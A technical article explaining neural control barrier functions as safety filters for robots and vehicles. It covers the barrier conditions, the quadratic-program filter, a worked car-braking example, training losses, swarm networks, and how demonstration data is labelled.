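# Neural control barrier functions learned from data and used as safety filters

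## What a control barrier function is and how it filters actions

A control barrier function assigns a number to every state of a machine and is used to keep the machine out of states it must never enter, such as a collision. If the number is zero or more, some choice of actions can keep the machine safe from then on. The number is negative in any state where the machine has already failed. A safety filter uses the function while the machine runs. It sits between the nominal policy (the controller that does the task) and the motors, passes safe actions through unchanged, and replaces an unsafe action with the closest one that stops the number from falling too fast. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, names modularity as the advantage of this design, because the same filter can supervise a classical planner, a learned policy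 or a human operator.

Engineers have used such filters in adaptive cruise control, walking robots and quadrotors. They can derive the function by hand for a simple machine but not for most real ones, so researchers increasingly train a neural network to serve as the function. This network is called a neural control barrier function, and it has to meet the same conditions as a formula would.

### The system and the states it must avoid

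The state x collects whatever one needs to predict the machine's motion. For a car driving straight at a wall, that is the distance d to the wall in metres and the speed v towards it in metres per second. The action u is what the controller sets, here the braking deceleration, which can reach at most a = 5 m/s² (a negative u means throttle). Most of the theory covers control-affine systems:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

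Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the drift (how the state changes when u is zero), and g(x) is how strongly the action affects each state variable. "Affine" means the action enters linearly, with no squares or products of actions, but f and g can be nonlinear in x. For the car, ḋ = −v and v̇ = −u, so f = (−v, 0) and g = (0, −1).

The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, which for the car are those with d < 0. A failure margin ℓ(x) is a given function that is negative exactly on the failure set. For the car, we can use ℓ(x) = d.

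Being outside the failure set now does not guarantee that the car can stay outside it. A car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s has not hit anything, but it needs v²/(2a) = 10 m to stop, so a crash is already certain. The filter therefore has to keep the car inside a smaller set that it never has to leave. A set is forward invariant under a given controller if the system stays in the set whenever it starts there. It is control-invariant if some choice of allowed actions makes it forward invariant. For a car with limited brakes, the set d ≥ 0 is not control-invariant, but the set of states where d is at least the stopping distance is. This is also the largest control-invariant set that avoids the wall. Derajić calls it the maximal safe set, and no valid barrier can certify states outside it.

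### The barrier condition

Let h be a continuously differentiable function of the state. It is a valid control barrier function if it meets two conditions:

1. h(x) < 0 at every state in the failure set.
2. At every state with h(x) ≥ 0, some allowed action u satisfies ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

By the chain rule, the left side of the inequality is ḣ, the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Papers usually write it as ḣ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u, where L_f h and L_g h are the Lie derivatives of h along f and g. The function α on the right is an extended class-K function, meaning that it is continuous and strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The most common choice is α(h) = γh with a constant γ > 0. The limits of the actuators are part of the definition because they determine which inputs are allowed.

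A candidate is a function that has only been proposed as a barrier. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin et al., 2023) calls any function that meets condition 1 a candidate, and stresses that constructing one is much easier than verifying condition 2 under limits on the actions.

The inequality keeps the system inside the region by limiting how fast h can fall. With α(h) = γh, it becomes ḣ ≥ −γh, which implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt). So h can shrink by at most a fixed fraction each second, and it cannot pass through zero. Any other α similarly lets h fall quickly deep inside the region, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at h = 0. If the inequality also holds in a band outside the region, where α(h) is negative, it forces h to rise there, so the system drifts back after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues,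 2019) states both results in a single theorem.

Their theorem requires the functions f and g and the controller to be locally Lipschitz (no infinitely steep changes), so that the equation of motion has exactly one solution. It also requires that the gradient of h not vanish where h = 0. A small example shows what goes wrong without this second condition. Suppose a point moves along a line at ẋ = −1, with no action available, and take h(x) = x³. For x ≥ 0 we have ḣ = −3x², which meets the barrier condition with equality if α(s) = 3s^(2/3) for s ≥ 0. The point still passes through zero and leaves the region. The slope of h is zero at the boundary, so ḣ is zero there whether or not the point is crossing. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradient condition with two others: α itself must be locally Lipschitz, which s^(2/3)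 is not at zero, and the inequality must hold on an open set around the region. This is useful for a neural network, since the designer picks α but has little control over the gradient of a trained network at its zero level.

The barrier condition is also not very restrictive. Ames and colleagues show that if some controller keeps a closed and bounded region {h ≥ 0} forward invariant, and the gradient of h does not vanish on the region's boundary, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that region for some α. The hard part is therefore finding a control-invariant set, because the barrier condition then follows with little extra work.

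### The filter as a small optimisation problem

At a given moment the filter has the state x, so f, g, h and ∇h are just numbers and the barrier condition is a linear inequality in u. The filter can therefore look for the allowed action closest to the nominal one:

minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

This is the CBF-QP, a quadratic program that the filter solves afresh at every control step. With one barrier and no limits on the action, pencil and paper suffice. Write b for L_g h(x) and c for L_f h(x) + α(h(x)), so that the constraint reads b·u + c ≥ 0. The optimality conditions give u = u_nom + λb, where the multiplier λ is non-negative and is zero unless the constraint is tight. If the nominal action already satisfies the constraint, then λ = 0 and the action passes through. If not, the constraint holds with equality, b·u_nom + λ‖b‖² + c = 0, and solving for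 λ gives the whole filter in one line:

u = u_nom + b · max(0, −(b·u_nom + c)) / ‖b‖²

The safe actions form a half-space, and the filter moves any unsafe action to the nearest point on its boundary. The formula breaks down where b = 0. The action has no effect on ḣ there, so the drift alone must satisfy the inequality.

Each further barrier, and each limit on the actions, adds another linear constraint. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) handles two barriers in the plane with four cases: neither constraint is tight, only the first is, only the second is, or both are. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) extend the formula to any number of constraints. Each combination of tight constraints has its own closed form. Because the number of combinations grows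 rapidly, their method calls a solver only when the system moves from one combination to another. They want to avoid solvers because in aerospace someone has to certify the solver for every flight scenario, and in reinforcement learning thousands of simulated robots would each need a solution at every step. They also show that the filtered controller is locally Lipschitz, as the invariance theorem requires, if the program has a solution everywhere in the domain and the tight constraints are linearly independent.

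### A car and a wall

The margin itself, h = d, does not work as a barrier because its rate of change, ḣ = −v, does not contain the action u. The action affects the distance only by changing the speed, so u first appears in the second derivative of d. (Control engineers say that d has relative degree two.) The barrier condition becomes −v ≥ −α(d), so in any given state either every action satisfies it or none does. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that this happens with any function of relative degree higher than one. With α(h) = h, a car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s satisfies −20 ≥ −30, so the filter passes full throttle even though the car needs 40 m to stop.

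Subtracting the stopping distance repairs this:

h = d − v²/(2a)

Now ḣ = −v + (v/a)u, so the action appears in the first derivative. Both conditions hold. In the failure set d is negative, so h is too. Wherever h ≥ 0, full braking (u = a) is an allowed action that gives ḣ = 0, which is at least −α(h). (For a car rolling away from the wall, one sets h = d, and the two pieces join smoothly at v = 0.) The value of h is the gap that would remain if the driver braked fully from now on. This makes it an instance of the safety value, which is the lowest margin the system will reach under the best policy.

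When the car is at d = 12 and v = 10, h = 12 − 100/10 = 2, L_f h = −10 and L_g h = 10/5 = 2. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition is −10 + 2u ≥ −2, so the filter requires braking of at least 4 m/s². The closed form gives the same result for a coasting driver. With u_nom = 0, b = 2 and c = −8, the correction is 2 · 8/4 = 4. If the driver is already braking at 4.5 m/s², the filter leaves the braking unchanged. The table shows how the required braking increases as the car gets closer at the same speed.

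| Distance at 10 m/s | h | Least braking that the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | −5 m/s² (throttle is fine) |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 12 m | 2 | 4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 9 m | −1 | 5.5 m/s² (more than the brakes have) |

The choice of α changes when and how hard the filter brakes, but not the region. With α(h) = 2h, the filter starts braking at 15 m and requires at least 3 m/s² at 12 m. With α(h) = h/2, it starts at 30 m and requires at least 4.5 m/s² at 12 m. A larger γ in α(h) = γh therefore makes the filter intervene later and then brake harder.

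If the driver at 12 m keeps a foot on the throttle, the filter holds the condition at equality and h decays as 2e^(−t). Braking climbs to about 4.4 m/s², then eases off as the car slows, and the car keeps approaching the wall without reaching it. This assumes that the brakes can deliver 5 m/s² and that the filter runs often enough, and both assumptions can fail on real machines.

### Where the idea came from

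The core of the argument dates from the 1940s, when Mitio Nagumo showed that, for a system without inputs, a region {h ≥ 0} is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere on its edge, again provided that the gradient of h does not vanish there. Prajna and Jadbabaie brought a related test into computer-aided verification in 2004. Their barrier certificates prove that a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with sudden switches, never reaches an unsafe set. Wieland and Allgöwer added control inputs in 2007, and *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) credits them with the first control barrier functions.

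Those early versions in effect required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the region, which is too strict for the car. Since ḣ = −v + (v/a)u, the rule requires u ≥ a whenever the car moves towards the wall, so the filter would brake fully whether the wall is 12 m or 1,200 m away. Enforcing Nagumo's inequality only at the edge has the opposite fault. The filter does nothing until h reaches zero, then jumps to full braking, and such jumps tend to make a controller chatter.

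The term −α(h) is the compromise between the two. Ames and colleagues introduced it in 2014, in a paper on adaptive cruise control that also presented the quadratic program. Their first version used a function that grows to infinity at the edge of the region. By 2016 they had added a kind that falls to zero at the edge and has the advantage of still being defined outside the region. Their 2019 survey focuses on this second kind.

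### How limits on the actions break a hand-made barrier

If the actions had no limits, almost any candidate function would work, because a large enough u satisfies the inequality whatever the drift, as long as L_g h is never zero. Actuator limits make the design difficult, yet So and colleagues observe that many papers on barrier functions leave them out. *Predictive Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions and its Application to Time-Varying Constraints* (2025) similarly describes design as straightforward when the inputs are large enough and the dynamics are locally controllable at the boundary, and notoriously hard otherwise.

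In their 2016 paper on cruise control, Ames and colleagues require a car to keep a headway of 1.8 seconds, which gives the candidate h = d − 1.8v. Because h contains the speed, the action appears in ḣ, and h is a valid barrier if wheel force is unlimited. In their simulation, the filter kept the headway, but with more acceleration and braking than the usual comfort limits permit. The same rule fails for the car approaching the wall, whose braking is limited to 5 m/s². On the edge of the region, where d = 1.8v, the barrier condition requires −v + 1.8u ≥ 0, so u ≥ v/1.8. Above 9 m/s, this exceeds the braking limit, and no allowed action satisfies the condition. Above 18 m/s, the rule also admits states from which a crash is certain. For example, at 20 m/s it allows a distance of 36 m, but the car needs 40 m to stop.

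So and colleagues work through the same failure in its simplest form, the double integrator. A point has position p and velocity v (now positive when it moves away from the wall), the action u is its acceleration, with |u| ≤ 1, and p must stay non-negative. The textbook method for relative degree two, a higher-order barrier, uses h = v + kp with some k ≥ 0. As long as h ≥ 0, p can fall no faster than kp, so a point that starts at p ≥ 0 stays there. This is the same as the headway rule, with k equal to one over the headway.

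The allowed actions cannot always keep h ≥ 0. On the edge, where h = 0, v = −kp and so ḣ = u + kv = u − k²p, which is at most 1 − k²p. Once p exceeds 1/k², this is negative for every allowed action. With k = 1, the point at p = 4 and v = −4 has h = 0 and so counts as safe, but stopping from there takes 8 units of distance and the wall is only 4 away. According to So and colleagues, the only valid choice is k = 0, which forbids any motion towards the wall.

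The candidate fails at large distances because it permits an approach speed proportional to the distance p, while the robot can brake in time only from speeds up to √(2p). A straight line with any positive slope eventually exceeds a square root, so lowering the slope k moves the crossing farther out but doesn't remove it. With k = 0.1, the condition holds on the edge up to p = 100, which might be enough for a robot that never leaves a small hall. But at p = 50 the robot may then approach at a speed of only 5, although it could brake in time from 10.

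What works is to build the braking limit into the function. For lane keeping, Ames and colleagues use

h = y_max − sgn(ẏ)y − ẏ²/(2a_max)

where y is the sideways displacement from the middle of the lane, y_max = 0.9 m is the room on either side and a_max is the largest sideways acceleration allowed. It is the wall barrier again, turned sideways. But it exists because somebody could work out the stopping distance by hand. In the same paper Ames and colleagues warn that their general recipe for higher relative degree may fail once the inputs have limits, and they list the design of barriers for that case as an open question. Ten years on, Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra (2026), in *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions*, still describe it as challenging for systems with several state and input constraints.

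### Why people turn to learning

There are ways to compute a barrier when no formula is in sight, and each of them runs out somewhere.

One way to construct a barrier is to choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or a swerve, and define h(x) as the smallest safety margin the system would reach if it carried out that manoeuvre from x. Ames and colleagues show that under mild conditions the result is a valid barrier. For the car, with full braking as the manoeuvre, it is exactly d − v²/(2a). In general, though, the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre and differentiate through the simulation, which becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows. The simulation also has to end, so the designer needs a backup set in which the manoeuvre is known to stay safe indefinitely. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using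 Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, point out that the outcome depends strongly on this choice, and that a small backup set or an overly cautious manoeuvre makes the filter intervene too much. Turpin-Aguayo and colleagues shrink the backup set to a single equilibrium point, but their construction is for linear systems, and their example is a linearised F-16 model with five state variables.

Sum-of-squares programming searches for h among polynomials. A polynomial that can be written as a sum of squares is non-negative everywhere, and a computer can search for such a decomposition efficiently by semidefinite programming. The method rewrites the barrier conditions as statements that certain polynomials are sums of squares, so a solution gives both a barrier and a proof that it is valid. It requires f and g to be polynomials or to be replaced by polynomial approximations. Because the unknown h is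 multiplied by other unknowns, the solver has to alternate between them, improving one factor while holding the other fixed. Chun and colleagues note that such an iteration generally reaches only a local optimum. The problem also grows quickly with the number of variables, since a polynomial of degree four has 70 coefficients in four variables and 4,845 in sixteen. Robey and colleagues call sum-of-squares and analytic methods limited in scope and scalability.

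The most general method is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which computes the maximal safe set for nonlinear dynamics with action limits. Standard solvers lay a grid over the state space and work backwards from the failure set. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and five need ten billion. The practical limit is five dimensions according to So and colleagues, and roughly five or six according to Derajić, with computing times of seconds to minutes even for small problems. A robot that discovers new obstacles as it drives would have to recompute the set each time.

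A neural network needs no grid or polynomials, and once trained it computes h and its gradient fast enough for a control loop. For example, So and colleagues train one for an F-16 model with 16 state variables, and Derajić reaches systems with 13, both far too many for a grid. But training produces only a candidate barrier function. A sum-of-squares solver returns a proof along with its polynomial, whereas a network still needs a separate proof that the barrier condition holds between the states it was trained on. That proof can take far more computation than the training.

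## Turning the barrier conditions into a training loss

Training lowers a single number, the loss, by adjusting the network's parameters in small steps. The barrier conditions, however, are inequalities that must hold at infinitely many states. To turn them into a loss, researchers usually pick a finite set of states, measure how far the network violates each inequality there, and add up the violations. Robey and colleagues wrote down such a sum in 2020, and many later papers use a variant of it.

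### Three penalties and their margins

They started from a constrained problem: find the smallest function h that meets the inequalities at every sample while its slope stays under a set bound. If α is linear and h is a weighted sum of fixed functions, a standard solver can do this, with the slope bound checked afterwards. For a deep network the problem is no longer convex, so they moved the constraints into the loss as hinge penalties. Write [z]₊ for max(z, 0), which is zero while an inequality holds and grows in proportion to the violation. The loss is then

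w_s Σ_safe [m_s − h(x)]₊ + w_u Σ_unsafe [m_u + h(x)]₊ + w_d Σ [m_d − ḣ(x, u) − α(h(x))]₊

plus the squared size of the parameters. The first sum runs over samples labelled safe and penalises values of h below m_s. The second runs over unsafe samples and penalises values above −m_u. The third penalises samples where the barrier condition fails, or holds by less than m_d.

Without the margins m_s, m_u and m_d, the useless function h = 0 would have zero loss. The margins also leave some slack for the states between the samples, and a proof of validity can later use this slack. But a margin is meaningful only relative to the slope of h, since (for linear α) doubling h doubles every quantity in the sum.

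Large margins can force h to be steep. If a safe and an unsafe sample lie 0.5 m apart, with m_s = 3 and m_u = 0.5, h has to drop by 3.5 over half a metre, a slope of 7 per metre. The steeper h is, the less we can infer from a sample about nearby points. Robey and colleagues therefore leave safe samples that lie close to unsafe ones out of the first sum, so that h can fall more gradually, but keep them in the third.

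The weights w_s, w_u and w_d determine which violations training prioritizes when it cannot remove them all. For a problem with two aircraft, Robey and colleagues used a grid search to choose weights of 2, 2 and 15 and margins of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.05. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains barriers for robot swarms with a single margin of 0.02, a weight of 0.2 on the third sum and a weight of 1 on the others. The weight on the barrier condition is therefore 7.5 times the weight on each label term in the first paper and a fifth of it in the second. There is no standard setting, and the right one depends on the units of h and of the state. The constant in α seems to matter less. When Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 100 for robots with double-integrator dynamics, results barely changed between 0.1 and 10. Fewer robots reached their goals at 0.01, and more collided at 100.

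Recent papers mostly add terms to this sum. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) adds three penalties. The first makes the barrier condition fail for actions known to have led to unsafe states, the second keeps h from changing much between consecutive states, and the third lowers h on out-of-distribution states. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead changes the order of training. The network first learns only to separate safe from unsafe samples, and a second phase adds the barrier condition. The paper also puts an extra penalty on the unsafe samples with the highest values of h. It calls the training process "inherently challenging and somewhat heuristic".

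### Which action goes into the third penalty

The barrier condition requires only that some allowed action satisfy its bound on ḣ. Computing ḣ requires a specific action, though, and papers differ on where they get it.

Robey and colleagues use the action that the demonstrator took at that state. If the inequality holds for this action, then it holds for some action, which is all the condition requires. But it can fail for the demonstrator's action and still hold for another. For example, when the car from before is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the exact barrier d − v²/(2a) requires braking of at least 4 m/s² (with α(h) = h). A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² is still safe, because there is time to brake harder. However, the condition fails for this action, so the loss would penalise the correct barrier at this sample, and training would move h away from it. This is why Robey and colleagues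 want demonstrations that show how to move away from the unsafe set, not merely how to avoid entering it.

A second option is to train a policy network alongside h and plug in its action. Gradient descent then changes both networks, and the designer gets a controller as well as a barrier. The policy also has to do its job, so the loss needs a term that keeps it near some target action. Earlier methods used the nominal action as the target. Where the nominal action is unsafe, the two terms pull in opposite directions, and no choice of parameters brings the total to zero. Zhang and colleagues use the output of the CBF-QP as the target instead, computed with the current version of h. That action already meets the barrier condition, so the terms no longer compete. (Early in training the program often has no solution, so they let it violate the constraint at a high cost.)

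The third option is to use the best allowed action. Since ḣ = L_f h + L_g h u is linear in u, its maximum over a box of allowed actions lies at a corner, and each actuator can be treated separately. If actuator j can deliver anything between −ū_j and ū_j, then

max ḣ = L_f h + Σ_j |(L_g h)_j| ū_j

Each actuator pushes as hard as it can in whichever direction raises h. For the car this means full braking, which holds h constant, so the exact barrier gets no penalty at 12 m. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (Bhave and Khound, 2026) uses this expression in training for a double integrator, a planar aircraft and a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

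If the loss uses the best action, the penalty is zero exactly when some allowed action meets the condition with the required margin. The other two choices are stricter than the definition. For a single machine with a known model and box limits, there is little reason to use anything other than the best action. A jointly trained policy makes more sense in a swarm, where ḣ for one robot depends on what its neighbours do and no robot can compute the joint optimum by itself.

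### A loss of zero with an empty safe region

Without the first sum, the loss has an unwanted solution, which So and colleagues build from a control Lyapunov function. Such a function W is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else, and some action can always shrink it at a rate proportional to W. The solution is h = −W − d for a small positive d. This h is negative at every state, so its safe region is empty, but the loss barely increases.

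The simplest case is a point that drifts towards the origin, ẋ = −x, with failure at |x| > 1. Take W = x², so h = −x² − d. On the failure set h is below −1, as it should be. Since ḣ = 2x², the barrier condition with α(h) = h becomes 2x² ≥ x² + d, which holds wherever |x| ≥ √d. With d = 10⁻⁸, a sample is penalized only if it lies within 0.0001 of the origin, and a thousand random samples will usually all miss that interval. When they do, the useful barrier h = 1 − x² cannot have a lower loss. A margin in the third sum widens the interval, but the network can shrink it again by multiplying h by a large constant.

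The standard remedy is the first sum, which forces h to be positive on a set of states labelled safe. If the labels include a state from which failure is unavoidable, such as the car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, no valid barrier can satisfy them all. In that case, So and colleagues show that the trained network fits the labels but violates the barrier condition, so the region where h is positive is larger than the true control-invariant set. If the labels cover too little, the learned barrier can be valid but needlessly cautious. The ideal label set is the maximal safe set, but anyone who can compute that set already has a barrier.

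*Safe Control Under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Liu, Liu and Dolan, 2022) uses no safe labels and directly rewards a larger safe region. It adds a volume term to the loss, the sum of sigmoid(−h(x)) over sampled states, where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. The sigmoid is steepest where h is near zero, so the term expands the region mostly by raising h at states near its edge. Raising the term's weight from 0 to 200 more than tripled the region's volume, while the main loss stayed at a similar level.

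So and colleagues object that this term is never zero, even for the barrier with the largest possible region. A network that minimizes the combined loss may therefore violate the barrier condition somewhat if doing so enlarges the region. The weight on the term determines how much violation is traded for a larger region, but the designer cannot tell from the loss which weights are safe.

Liu and colleagues also rule out the empty region by construction. For a failure margin ℓ of relative degree two, their barrier amounts to

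h(x) = ℓ(x) + c ℓ̇(x) − (n(x) − n(x_e))²

where n is the neural network, c is a small learned constant and x_e is a state that the designer knows to be safe, such as a vehicle at rest. The square can only lower h, so the network can shrink the region but not extend it into the failure set (they also require ℓ ≥ 0 inside it). At x_e the square vanishes, so x_e always stays in. For the car, with c = 0 and a parked car as x_e, the network n(x) = v/√(2a) gives exactly d − v²/(2a). What remains to learn is how much to subtract, which is the part that depends on the limits of the actuators.

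### Searching for the worst states

Random sampling is a poor way to find violations of the barrier condition under actuator limits, because the violations may occupy only a small part of the boundary. Liu and colleagues use adversarial training to search for them. At a state on the boundary h = 0, they compute the largest ḣ over all allowed actions. If even that is negative, the actuators saturate, meaning that the system leaves the region even with the actuators at their limits. A critic searches for the boundary states with the worst saturation, and a learner changes the network to reduce saturation at those states.

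In each round, the critic starts with 500 boundary states, half new and half left over from the previous round. It takes 20 gradient steps to move them along the boundary towards worse saturation. The learner then takes one step on a weighted sum over the worst of these states.

Liu and colleagues tested this on a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables and four inputs. After training, 99.0% of sampled boundary states had an action that kept the system inside the region, compared with 78.7% for a hand-designed barrier whose parameters they also optimised. Between 99.0% and 99.6% of simulated runs stayed in the region, depending on the nominal policy. The average severity of saturation was 1.75, but running the critic for longer revealed a state where it was 15.2.

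So et al. call this kind of minimax training brittle, and experiments by Liu et al. suggest why. The critic searches by gradient ascent, so it may stop at a state that is not the worst, and the learner then corrects the wrong state. Correcting one state can also cause saturation at another. Training never finished with one counterexample per round. It took under two hours with 50 and eleven hours with 500, because finding boundary states is slow. The network trained successfully only after Liu et al. rewrote its inputs in different variables. So et al. avoid minimax training by learning the safety value of a fixed policy.

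A verifier can also find hard examples. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) alternates between training the network and running a solver that searches for states where the conditions fail, and adds each such state to the training set. Unlike gradient ascent, the solver can show that no violations remain, but only for networks small enough for it to handle.

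### Smooth networks, ReLU networks and their inputs

The filter uses both the value and the gradient of h, so the choice of activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit of the network, matters. A ReLU unit outputs max(z, 0), which makes the network piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps at the boundaries between pieces. Tanh units are smooth, so the gradient of a tanh network changes continuously.

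In the car example, a jump in the gradient can make the filter brake too hard or too gently. Suppose a network matches h = d − v²/(2a) exactly at speeds of 0, 5, 10 and 15 m/s and interpolates linearly between them. At d = 12 m and v = 10 m/s its value is correct, h = 2, but its slope in v is −1.5 just below 10 m/s and −2.5 just above, while the true slope is −2. The filter enforces −v + su ≥ −h, where s is the size of the slope and u is the braking, so it requires 5.3 m/s² of braking just below 10 m/s and 3.2 m/s² just above. The correct value is 4 m/s², and the brakes cannot deliver 5.3. Adding units makes the jumps smaller, but a network can match h closely and still have an inaccurate gradient.

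For these reasons, Robey et al., Liu et al., So et al., and Bhave and Khound all use tanh networks, and the theory of Robey et al. requires h to be twice differentiable. ReLU networks have an advantage in verification, because their piecewise-linear structure lets a verifier check the conditions exactly. That advantage has narrowed since *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* extended one family of verification methods to the gradients of smooth networks.

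A network's inputs can matter more than its activations. Bhave and Khound trained two quadrotor barriers on coordinates relative to an obstacle. One received nine numbers, including the size of the rotation rate but not its direction. In hover that size is zero and torque can only increase it, so the barrier can't represent torque as helpful. Near the edge of this barrier's region, the barrier condition held at 69.6% of sampled hovering states. The other barrier received a fuller set of body-fixed coordinates, and the condition held at 99.1%.

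### One network for many robots

In a swarm, the number of robots that matter to any one of them keeps changing, but an ordinary network takes inputs of fixed length. Graph networks solve this problem. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced their use in control barrier functions, and Zhang and colleagues developed the approach into GCBF+.

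In GCBF+, each robot's neighbours are the other robots within its sensing radius and the points within that radius where its laser scanner hits an obstacle. A small network encodes each neighbour's relative position and, where needed, its relative velocity. A second network assigns each neighbour an attention weight, and a last network turns the weighted sum into the robot's value of h. Every robot runs the same networks, so the team can be any size.

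The attention weights also keep h smooth. If a new neighbour came into range with full weight, h would jump, and the barrier condition does not cover jumps. Zhang and colleagues therefore require that a neighbour's influence on h, and the gradient of that influence, fall to zero at the sensing radius. They prove that a function meeting both this requirement and the barrier condition keeps a team of any size safe. The trained weights do fade out towards the radius, but this behaviour is learned from the data and the architecture does not enforce it. Training also relies on this smoothness, since it estimates ḣ from the change in h over one time step.

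GCBF+ trained its controller on 8 robots for about three hours and tested it on up to 1,024. On two tasks with simple dynamics and up to 128 obstacles, more than 98% of robots reached their goals without a collision. On harder dynamics, over 55% of robots succeeded with GCBF+, compared with under 10% with the 2023 version. Across the environments with more than 1,000 robots, GCBF+ reports that over 80% avoided collisions. That is a good result for a controller trained on eight robots, but up to 200 robots in a swarm of a thousand could still collide. Denser swarms also deadlock more often, because the robots don't cooperate and the nominal policy cannot find a way out.

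Later work builds on GCBF+ but does not remove all of these limits. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) trains a value function for reaching the goal together with the graph barrier and the policy. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that all robots move alike. Its network receives a description of how much each robot can change its velocity in every direction from its current state, so the same barrier also works for types of robot absent from training. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ as its low-level controller and leaves obstacles out of its scaling tests because deadlock is still a problem.

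### Why zero loss does not make a candidate valid

Every term in the loss is evaluated at a sample. When the barrier penalties of Zhang and colleagues reach zero, the CBF-QP is guaranteed a solution only at the sampled states. Between samples, the network's behavior is limited only by its smoothness. For example, the quadcopter barrier of Liu and colleagues satisfied the barrier condition on 99% of the boundary but violated it severely somewhere in the rest. Even 1% matters, because the filter holds the system near the boundary whenever the nominal policy pushes outward, so a single run can pass through many boundary states. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) assumes that a barrier trained with such penalties may be invalid, and monitors it during operation.

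A candidate can be valid even if its loss is positive. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* recommends margins larger than necessary, because the network may then meet the true conditions even if it never meets the stricter ones in the loss.

Zero loss can prove that the barrier conditions hold if the loss covers whole regions of states instead of points. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) passes entire sets of states through the network, computes guaranteed bounds on the output, and penalises the worst bound. Zero loss then means that the conditions hold at every state in those sets. However, each training step has to enclose the current boundary of the region in small pieces, and the method covers only systems without a control input. *Scalable Neural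 Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) trains a policy together with the barrier, and zero loss is again equivalent to a valid certificate. It relies on monotone networks, whose output either never decreases or never increases as an input grows. Without such a construction, the samples have to be close enough together, given the margins and the steepness of h, for the inequalities to hold at the states between them as well.

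## Choosing and labelling the data, and handling states it does not cover

The hinge loss needs states labelled safe, states labelled unsafe, and a way to compute ḣ at the safe ones. Real logs rarely provide all three. A log of careful driving contains no collisions, so it has no unsafe samples. A log that ends in a collision doesn't mark when the collision became unavoidable. For a rule such as "do not tailgate", it may be impossible to write down the failure set. Each of these gaps can be filled, but only by adding assumptions, and the quality of the trained barrier depends on them.

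### When every demonstration is safe

If the training data contains only safe samples, a function equal to any large positive constant has zero loss, but it classifies the whole state space as safe. Robey and colleagues prevent this by generating unsafe samples. They combine balls of radius ε around every demonstrated state into one region, sample states from a thin layer surrounding this region, and label them all unsafe, whether or not they are dangerous. These samples don't have to be collected by running the system, because the penalty on them depends only on the state, not the action. If the samples are dense enough, a network that fits them is negative all around the data, so its safe region stays inside the part of the state space that the demonstrators covered.

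Most of these "unsafe" labels are false, which makes the barrier more cautious. In a planar test, the only real constraint was that neither coordinate exceed 1. The demonstrations filled a ring around the origin, between radii of about 0.13 and 0.47, and the artificial unsafe samples lay on circles of radius 0.1 and 0.5. The learned safe region was a thinner ring, from 0.23 to 0.40. The area inside the ring counted as unsafe, although it was far from the constraint. Robey and colleagues therefore say that designers can leave out the artificial samples for any pocket from which the system must cross the learned safe region to reach failure. Once the system enters that region, the filter can keep it there. In their problem with two aircraft, which must stay 0.5 apart, they drew unsafe samples only from separations below 0.55.

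Demonstrators should include motion from the edges of the region back into it. In the same planar test, driving round the ring was not enough, so Robey and colleagues added runs that started near the outer edge and moved inward, and runs that started near the inner edge and moved outward. These runs help because the third penalty uses the demonstrator's action. Motion along the edge leaves h unchanged, so the barrier condition holds there with no margin. Motion straight back into the region raises h, which gives a margin without making h any steeper. For the car, a log of calm stops contains no states near the limit, and a log of late but gentle braking contains actions that violate the condition. The useful demonstration is hard braking from close range, which is easier to provide on a machine with strong actuators.

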